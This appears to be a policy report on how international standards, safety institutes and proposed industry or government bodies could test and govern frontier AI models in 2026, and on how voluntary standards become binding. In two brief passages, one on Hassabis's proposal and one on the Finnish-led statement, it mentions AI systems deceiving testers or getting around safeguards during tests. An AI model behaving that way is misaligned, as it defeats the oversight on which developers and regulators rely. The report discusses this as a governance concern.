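Singapore wants standards bodies to move faster. At SC 42's meeting there in April 2026, Choy Sauw Kook of Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, said that "standards can no longer follow mature markets" (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*). Ng Cher Pong, who leads the country's media and technology regulator, warned against a "glacial pace". Singapore's main proposal was ISO/IEC 42119-8, the draft standard on benchmarking and red teaming.

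A shared test method is much closer to the frontier of AI than a management framework is. Singapore has made the task easier by limiting the draft to systems that exchange text with a user. ISO lists it as a technical specification, which committees can publish while a subject is still developing or when they lack the agreement needed for a full standard. By June 2026, the document was still being drafted. If SC 42 approved the project early in 2026, ISO's usual timetables would put publication between late 2027 and early 2029.

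### The network of AI safety institutes

The government institutes that test advanced models are the most likely partners for the standards bodies. Ten members formed an international network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name matched a narrower mandate to improve how people measure and test AI. The UK is coordinating the network's work in 2026.

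The members have run three joint tests, mainly to find out whether different institutes can get comparable results:

- In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models. Small differences in method affected the results.
- In February 2025 members tested how well two models followed safety rules in ten languages. Safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and so was the agreement between automated graders and human reviewers.
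- In July 2025 members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber risks. This exercise was more about how to run such tests than about ranking the agents.

The United States founded the network but is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third tests. It has since helped lead the work on guidance. CAISI, the American institute, hosted the San Diego meeting where members compared their practices for automated tests. In February 2026 the members announced eight points of agreement, including that testers should state their objective beforehand and report enough detail for others to repeat the work. They could not agree on how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities or how flexible a reporting template should be.

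The network's first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), followed in July. It advises outside testers on choosing, running and checking automated tests. It calls for grading every model by the same rules but allows different prompts if the aim is to find out the most each model can do. It also advises testers to compare automated grades with human judgements on a sample of answers.

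This guidance is useful, but it covers only part of what frontier developers need to test. It excludes red teaming, most of the problems specific to testing agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. The network took 20 months from its founding to publish it, longer than ISO's shortest timetable. The institutes know more about frontier models than most standards committees do, but they also have to reach agreement, and so far they have not been much faster. They plan to address agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by the UK's AISI.

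### CAISI and the American route

CAISI links AI evaluation to standards-setting because it is part of NIST, the US standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI and to help industry write voluntary standards. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST says CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Given those aims, the network seems unlikely to admit China soon.

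NIST is trying to shorten the slowest part of the standards process by writing what it calls zero drafts. It collects views on a topic, publishes a concept paper, writes a detailed draft and revises it after public comment. A standards body then receives a nearly complete text with the proposal for a standard, much as ETSI did with the British code, though the body's members can still change anything.

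NIST's zero drafts pilot has had modest results so far. NIST announced it in March 2025 and published the first complete draft, on how companies should document models and data for the public, in July 2026. Comments closed in September, and NIST plans to send the draft to INCITS's AI committee, which can propose it internationally. The other topic, how to test and evaluate AI, had only an outline at the end of July. Zero drafts may well shorten the time a text spends inside SC 42, but a fair estimate of the total time has to include the 16 months between the pilot's announcement and the first draft.

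### Three ways for institutes to feed standards

The 2024 policy brief suggested that institutes could work in three different groups. It rated each on how quickly it could respond, how legitimate other countries would find it, and how much expertise it would have. One group would be the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, an AI safety agreement between the EU and ten countries, most of them US allies.

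| Group | Response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable subject | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds | The institutes' network, with a similar membership, has published test guidance but no thresholds |
| United States and China, perhaps with others | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans | No joint standard |
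| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Methods for understanding how models work | Singapore has proposed a test specification; NIST is preparing drafts |

The brief described these groups as complementary. The signatories could agree on a text and then take it to SC 42. Some network members have begun to do roughly this as individual countries, but the network as a whole has no link to SC 42. It is not on the liaison list on ISO's website, which includes ITU, IEEE, ETSI, the European Commission and MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Full liaison status would let the network see drafts and propose projects, though an informal group of governments might not qualify. Members can also send their experts through national delegations.

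China is already a full member of SC 42, so that committee is the easiest place for Chinese and Western institutes to work on the same text. There is some interest on the Chinese side. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, called for countries to coordinate their safety tests so that others can compare and review the evidence. Its contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax and the British Standards Institution, among others, but the report does not speak for these organisations. Its call for comparable evidence also falls well short of agreement on a test.

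### From a test protocol to a standard

No method from the institutes' network has yet become an international standard, but one can estimate how long it would take. Capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to find the most a model can do, is one example. CAISI's draft guidance calls this "performance optimisation", so even the name still needs agreement. The dates from 2027 onwards are estimates that assume a 24-month project and no serious dispute.

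| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | CAISI and other network members compare their practices in San Diego |
| February 2026 | The network agrees that testers should choose between measuring best performance and typical use |
| March 2026 | Public comments close on CAISI's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2 |
| July 2026 | The network publishes its own advice on elicitation |
| January 2027 | A national body proposes a standard to SC 42 |
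| April 2027 | Members approve the project and a working group starts drafting |
| Early 2028 | National bodies comment on a committee draft |
| Second half of 2028 | National bodies vote in the enquiry ballot |
| April 2029 | ISO and IEC publish the standard |

That is three years and four months after the San Diego meeting. A 36-month project would finish in April 2030, and a technical specification on the shortest timetable would finish in October 2028. If the United States first adopted a national standard and then used the fast track, SC 42 would need less time, but INCITS would have to do more of the work beforehand.

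The delay would most harm a standard that named particular benchmarks or set a pass mark, since a test that separates strong models from weak ones in 2027 may be too easy by 2029. SC 42 could limit the standard to rules on how to run and report a test, and leave the questions, tools and pass marks to institutes that can update them every few months.

Such a split would let SC 42 keep up with how people test frontier models, though it cannot keep up with the models themselves. It would also give the institutes a lot of power, because whoever sets the test questions largely decides which models pass. Countries outside the network, including China and most of the Global South, would have voted on the standard but have no say in the part that changes.

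## Is a new international body needed, and who proposes one?

Between June and September 2026, AI companies and US officials put forward six plans for organisations that would set or apply standards for advanced AI. Five of the six came from AI companies or had AI companies among the founders. Three of them copy FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Governments also made proposals, including one for a UN-backed institution.

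The national AI safety institutes could do much of what a new international body would do, if laws gave them access to models before release. A new body would more likely be needed if the United States and China wanted to check each other's compliance with a shared limit.

| Proposal | Members | Powers | Funding | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appia Foundation (June) | 13 founding organisations, open to others | Writes specifications for assessors | Probably its members | Founded |
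| Altman's forum (July) | Governments, technical experts and others, led by the US | Sets standards; could reserve technology for those who follow them | Not specified | Proposal only |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Mostly independent experts on the board, with industry, government and open-source members | Tests models; a pass could become a condition of US release | Mostly industry | Partly taken up in the Standards Authority |
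| Treasury plan (July) | A regulator under the SEC, with AI and financial companies helping to set standards | Vets the safety of models | Undecided | Stalled |
| OpenAI's institute plan (September) | CAISI and institutes in ten other countries | Sets technical standards, without licensing | Not specified | Proposal, though it would use existing institutes |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (September) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Rules for testing, incident reports and auditors; enforcement undecided | Not announced | In preparation |

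### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts shared software and standards projects, announced the Appia Foundation on 17 June. Its founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard. The founding members did not include Anthropic, Meta or any Chinese company.

Appia plans to turn the general requirements in ISO and IEC standards into criteria that an assessor can test. The specifications will come in modules, so that companies can pass evidence about one component down the supply chain. For example, if a bank built a loan assessment tool on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would show that the model meets the relevant modules, and the bank would reuse that evidence and pay only for an assessment of its own tool. This could avoid a lot of repeated testing, though the evidence may no longer hold once the bank fine-tunes the model or connects it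 to customer records.

According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia should also give national and international institutions a shared technical language, so they can trust each other's work. Appia's specifications will be voluntary, but they could become international standards fairly quickly. Its host, the Joint Development Foundation, has used ISO and IEC's fast procedure for outside documents before. The foundation's OpenChain specification, on complying with open source licences, became ISO/IEC 5230 in 2020.

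Appia covers AI in general, including tools that make decisions about loans and jobs. It will help with frontier safety only if its members write modules on dangerous capabilities.

### Altman's US-led forum

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, two weeks after AI executives had discussed common standards with world leaders at a G7 summit in France. In the forum, government representatives, independent experts and others would agree on standards and analyse what models can do and how dangerous they are. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes Altman's offer to make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

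That offer would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join, but it would do less to restrain the leading developers, which already have the technology. Altman wants the forum to govern them too, and to guard against commercial pressure to race, but has not explained what it could do to a developer that broke the rules. Compliance would also be difficult to check because developers train models inside data centres that outsiders rarely see. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution argued that the G7 should accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement is enforceable.

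### Hassabis and the FINRA model

US law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA. It examines its members and can fine or expel them. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses benchmarks, and the scores on them that make a model "frontier-class". Models below those scores are exempt.
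2. Frontier developers voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that affect national security.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, developers have to pass them before releasing a frontier model in the United States. This could apply to foreign models and to those with open weights.

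The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, or six to twelve times in the 18 to 36 months that ISO allows for one standard. It would start by designing tests with the developers and later write its own secret ones, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the watchdog to have a board with an independent majority and hoped it would be working before the end of the year. The urgency came partly from a prediction that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could appear in open models within 18 months. Companies had a more immediate reason to want clear rules, because an export-control order in June had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models,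 and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without an established procedure.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. But Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside testing before release, and a body with international reach whose terms the United States would set.

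Such a body could influence developers elsewhere without a treaty, because most of them want American customers. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, compares this with medicines, where many regulators rely heavily on US Food and Drug Administration decisions. But Kahn points out that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never offer it for sale. A check 30 days before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face incident, which happened during internal testing.

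### How the Treasury plan stalled

Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one. According to the version republished in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the SEC, and both Silicon Valley and Wall Street would help set safety standards. Banks wanted a role because of the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Officials had not decided how to fund the regulator or what its assessments would involve, and President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan.

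Kahn explains the seemingly odd choice of the SEC to oversee AI safety by noting that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. That authority concerns the securities industry, so Congress would probably have to extend it before a regulator could block a model's release.

By September the White House effort had stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both may be true, since officials could have lost interest once the two executives objected. The White House then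 told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

### OpenAI's plan for national institutes

OpenAI's September proposal on standards for self-improving AI would use government institutes instead of a new regulator. Constantin reports that the work would go through CAISI and national industry bodies, and build on institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The list leaves out China but includes Germany and India, which are not individual members of the institutes' existing network, so OpenAI seems to want a somewhat larger group.

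OpenAI also wants the institutes to accept each other's evidence, which would be a form of mutual recognition. In the United States, its June blueprint, as thezvi quotes it, would make CAISI's evaluation of the most capable models mandatory but would not let CAISI "approve or block deployments". OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* would also let CAISI certify outside evaluators.

OpenAI argues that governments should be directly involved because no company can match their access to classified intelligence or their knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear defence. This is a good reason, since a tester who does not know which steps in making a weapon are hardest cannot easily tell whether a model's advice matters.

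The plan depends heavily on CAISI. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. The administration had already replaced its first choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic. An international network that relies on one institute for access to most frontier developers could lose that access whenever politics in Washington changes.

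### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

With the federal plan stalled, the three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decided to set up a body themselves. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that they were already in talks when, on 12 September, Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed three days later that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

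Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's planned AI safety group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

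李 gives the most detail about what the authority would do. The authority would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, define what companies must do to meet their existing voluntary commitments, and approve auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members wanted it to add to CAISI's tests because they thought CAISI lacked the resources for all the testing that frontier models need.

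Possible leaders included former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, were candidates for scientific adviser. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which shows how hard it is to find people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

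Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, though the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would choose the benchmarks used to decide this, so in practice three companies could have a large say in which of their competitors are assessed.

The Standards Authority would also lack the legally required membership that makes FINRA effective. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do most of its business, whereas a developer that left the Standards Authority could go on selling its models and might lose only some customers' trust.

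### Proposals from governments and the UN

On 21 September the Finnish president's office published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which warns of serious safety and security risks and cites AI systems that got around safeguards during tests. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported it (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They asked for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

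The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China joined the 21 countries. Nearly all frontier developers are based in those two countries, so an institution without them would have few models to inspect. Its members could still set conditions for selling models in their own markets, and the EU market is large enough to matter to companies.

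Two days later the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman asked for international standards on measuring capabilities and for secure channels for governments and infrastructure operators to warn each other of threats. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states assess frontier models.

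The UN General Assembly set up Bengio's panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution. The panel summarises scientific evidence, and the dialogue lets governments and others discuss policy. Neither tests models or writes standards. They could help a future agency by giving countries a common account of the risks, as scientific panels have done for climate talks.

China has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, President Xi Jinping offered Chinese AI technology and training to developing countries and argued that no single country should dominate AI. Kahn saw the speech as support for China's plan to shape global rules through the new organisation. The organisation seems to appeal to poorer countries more for access to AI than for limits on it.

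Many Chinese experts also favour a role for the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends a UN-centred system and criticises export controls as an obstacle to cooperation. Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. A UN-centred system would suit China, which has much more support in the UN than in US-led groups, but the recommendation may still be sincere.

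Some governments have been more cautious about institutions. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said AI may eventually need layers of safeguards and standards like those in civil aviation, and that no country can deal with AI safety alone (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement from 10 November, also states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks by itself. This is a reason to cooperate, but it does not settle which institution should do what.

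### The argument over self-regulation

Critics of an industry body point first to FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises lawyers in disputes with brokers, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it is still hard to explain why FINRA labelled none.

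A deeper problem is that AI companies may fund their own evaluators. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this arrangement to banks paying agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts of interest by requiring public members to outnumber industry members on its board. The paper's three writers, who include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, warn that this protection can weaken over time as public members develop conflicts of their own.

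Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to rivals writing them. Although Cohere has a commercial interest, the concern is reasonable because the Standards Authority would define "frontier" before deciding who could become a member. Rivals who agree to slow development might also break competition law, a risk that federal supervision could reduce.

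Others doubt that a voluntary body would change much. Bengio understands the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. Three of the Frontier Model Forum's founders are now planning the Standards Authority. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public worry without solving the problem.

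Supporters reply that testing frontier models takes rare skills and a lot of compute, and that industry can pay for both sooner than Congress will. Hassabis made this argument in July, and the Council on Foreign Relations writers agree that expertise has moved into private companies. The political argument may be even stronger, because Trump has called warnings about AI risks "hoaxes", while David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes AI regulation, preferred an industry body to direct federal control. Kahn concludes that a FINRA-like body may be the best anyone can get from the current administration. OpenAI promised in its policy statement to work on voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support".

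These replies justify using the industry's money and staff, but not letting companies decide what counts as safe. The Council on Foreign Relations writers suggest that only money from outside the industry should pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would fund shared testing equipment, which an engineering organisation such as MLCommons could run. Evaluation would be separate from both. The proposal's weak point is the outside money. The federal government has shown little interest in providing it, and a foundation with enough to spend might well have made its fortune from AI.

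If the Standards Authority opens, a good test of its independence would be whether it ever publishes a result that delays a release by one of its founders.

### The four designs compared

The proposals follow four broad designs. The Standards Authority is an industry self-regulator, and the Hassabis and Treasury plans add federal supervision to that model. Altman's forum is closest to a club of governments whose members follow common rules and share the benefits. OpenAI's September plan is a network of national institutes. The 21 countries suggested an institution that could become a universal agency, open to every state. Appia does not fit neatly into any of these designs because it writes specifications but would not enforce compliance.

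| | Industry self-regulator | Club of governments | Network of national institutes | Universal agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months, if the founders agree | Probably a year or more | Already exists, but took 20 months to publish its first full guidance | Probably many years |
| Independence from developers | Low without outside funding and supervision | Medium, as governments may protect their own companies | Fairly high while public money pays for it | High from companies, lower from powerful states |
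| Technical access | Best for the founders' own models | Depends on members' laws | Good in the US and UK, weaker elsewhere | Poor at first |
| Place for China | None planned | Unlikely under US leadership | Not a member | Full member, if it joins |
| Place for chip-importing countries | Little say | Gain technology by accepting the club's rules | A few members, such as Kenya and Singapore | A formal vote |
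| Power to enforce | Bad publicity or expulsion, unless a law adds more | Could restrict access to technology or markets | None of its own; relies on national laws | Whatever a treaty gives it |

Technical access and the inclusion of China are the hardest to combine. An American company would be reluctant to give an unreleased model to an agency with Chinese inspectors, and the US government might forbid it. Even a purely American body would have to worry about theft. The Council on Foreign Relations writers expect that any organisation with early access to every frontier laboratory's models would become one of the world's main espionage targets.

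A network can avoid part of this problem because the models and secret test questions never have to leave the country. Each institute would test its own country's models by a common method and share the results. The others could check whether an institute reports honestly and tests well by asking it to test an open-weight model that they can all examine. If its scores match theirs, they have more reason to believe its results on models that only it can see. It could still lie about a more important model, so this would work better between allies than between rivals. Importing countries without an institute could join in the shared tests if the richer members lent them staff and compute.

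Enforcement power matters less for some subjects than for others. Companies may agree to report incidents in a common format because doing so is little burden and they learn from one another's failures. But a company could lose billions of dollars and its lead over competitors if a rule stopped it from releasing a model or training the next one. Members of a self-regulator would be most tempted to leave over such a rule. National laws could hold them to it, and several governments could write the same test into their laws without creating an agency to run it. An agency with power over chip supply would be a much stronger version of the club, and would need agreement from the countries that make the chips.

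The network of institutes therefore looks like the best starting point for testing and incident reporting. It already has public staff and some experience of joint tests, and it could send its methods to SC 42, where China has a vote. Its members would need legal rights to examine models, including those that companies use only internally, and CAISI would need more stable leadership. Industry could still help by paying for shared testing tools. A supervised self-regulator would be a reasonable second choice if Congress made membership compulsory.

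The network would not be enough for an agreement between the United States and China to stop AI development at a particular capability. Neither government would trust the other's institute on something so important, so inspectors both sides trusted would have to see evidence from inside the developers' data centres. Governments could create a new agency without first settling every other question about AI, and it could start with a narrow task such as Amodei's proposed ban on AI-designed biological weapons.

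## How can a voluntary standard bind developers in several countries?

A standard becomes binding when developers face consequences for ignoring it, such as fines, lost contracts or exclusion from a market. Several governments can use the same standard in their own laws, so a developer could face the same requirement in many countries without a treaty. That has not yet happened for frontier safety. Neither EU nor US law requires frontier developers to meet a named international safety standard, although several laws allow for one.

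### Six routes to an obligation

A voluntary standard becomes binding most directly when a law cites it. China has done this with a national standard, GB 45438, which since September 2025 has set out how companies must label AI-generated content. A legislature can cite a particular edition or whichever edition is current. US federal agencies have to cite a particular edition, so they need a new rule to adopt each update. Citing the current edition avoids the delay of making a new rule, but it lets a committee of mostly foreign members change a country's law.

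Governments can also require their suppliers to meet a standard. US defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must follow NIST SP 800-171, a set of security controls. Such requirements only affect companies that want government contracts, and an AI developer might meet the standard only in the version of its product it sells to the government.

Private contracts can bind companies in different countries more easily than laws can. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies created a security standard called PCI DSS, and shops around the world follow it because their contracts for accepting cards require it. Banks and cloud companies could also write an AI standard into their contracts with developers, but customers mostly worry about harm to themselves, so a bank has little reason to pay for tests of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

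An insurer can refuse cover to companies that do not meet a standard, or charge them more. AIUC, which insures AI agents, has its own standard, AIUC-1. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute now offer certification to AIUC-1 alongside an established security examination, with new technical tests every quarter. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and they have none for an AI catastrophe. Such a catastrophe could also cost more than any policy would pay.

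Courts can give a standard force through liability. In American negligence cases, an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to take precautions. A published AI standard would help a claimant show what a careful developer does, but a developer that followed it could still be held liable. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software. Under these rules, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Breaking a purely voluntary standard does not create this presumption.

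The last route is to make compliance with a standard a condition of access to a market. The American state laws on frontier AI cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm notes that only a handful of models exceed the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but it cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Governments could also require compliance for chip export licences or data centre permits.

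### The EU's presumption of conformity

EU product laws set general goals and leave much of the technical detail to standards bodies. Under the AI Act, the process has six steps:

1. The Act sets a requirement in broad terms, for example that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust.
2. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard that covers the requirement.
3. A committee such as JTC 21 writes the standard, sometimes starting from an ISO/IEC text, and national bodies vote on it.
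4. The Commission checks the text against its request and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*.
5. Regulators then presume that a company following this "harmonised standard" meets the legal requirements it covers.
6. A regulator can still show that the company has broken the law. A company can also ignore the standard and prove its compliance in another way.

The standard remains voluntary, but a company that departs from it has to show the regulator how it complies. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited that standard. If the standards bodies fail to deliver a suitable text, the Commission can write "common specifications" that have the same effect as a cited standard.

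The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but none exists yet, because the Commission's request to the standards bodies was for high-risk systems. For now, developers of general-purpose models can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply, although signing it does not create a presumption of conformity. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

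Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That gives them a strong reason to follow the voluntary code. Replacing the code with a harmonised standard could take three years or more, judging by the work on high-risk systems.

### State laws in the US

American state laws mostly require a company to publish its own safety rules and then hold it to them. California's SB 53 applies in full to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model above its compute threshold. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not require any particular standard, but if a developer promises in its framework to follow ISO/IEC 42001 and fails to,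 California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach because companies have much of the expertise and fixed rules could soon be out of date. The law lets companies design their own practices while the government checks their claims and gathers evidence for later policy. The drawback is that the more a company promises, the more promises it could break. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. This would remove the advantage of promising little, though agencies would first need standards worth enforcing.

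International standards could also affect which companies California regulates. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the department has to consider the thresholds in international standards. An agreed method of counting training compute could therefore become part of the law's definitions.

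New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's model. Illinois also requires developers to describe how they use national and international standards, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). It goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the Illinois law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing their reports.

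The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to imposing an external standard, but it governs the auditor's work and does not set how safe a model must be. Auditors of frontier AI are still developing the kind of generally accepted standards that accountants have long had.

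Massachusetts may go further than Illinois, where audits check whether developers did what they promised. It may have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, which could show that a model is dangerous even if its developer kept every promise. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the state Senate passed the testing provision as part of a larger bill, but the House version leaves it out. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

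OpenAI's Lehane (2026) argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states can create a de facto national standard by passing matching laws, which could then become the basis for a US-led global framework. Matching laws would make compliance cheaper. But two companies can meet all three existing laws with different tests and limits on risk, so countries that copied them would adopt a list of duties without a common measure of safety.

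### The White House accord and proposals for federal law

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

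In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By 31 January 2027 the companies must also have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Because these standards are internal, each company will write the standard that it has to meet.

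The auditor's task has the same limitation. Under the clause quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), external auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed.

The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai points out. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls and ask it to look at only a few of them. Desai's own firm, Schellman, which certified Anthropic's AI management system, sells audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who can provide them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, since safety claims currently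 depend on companies' own tests or on assessors they choose.

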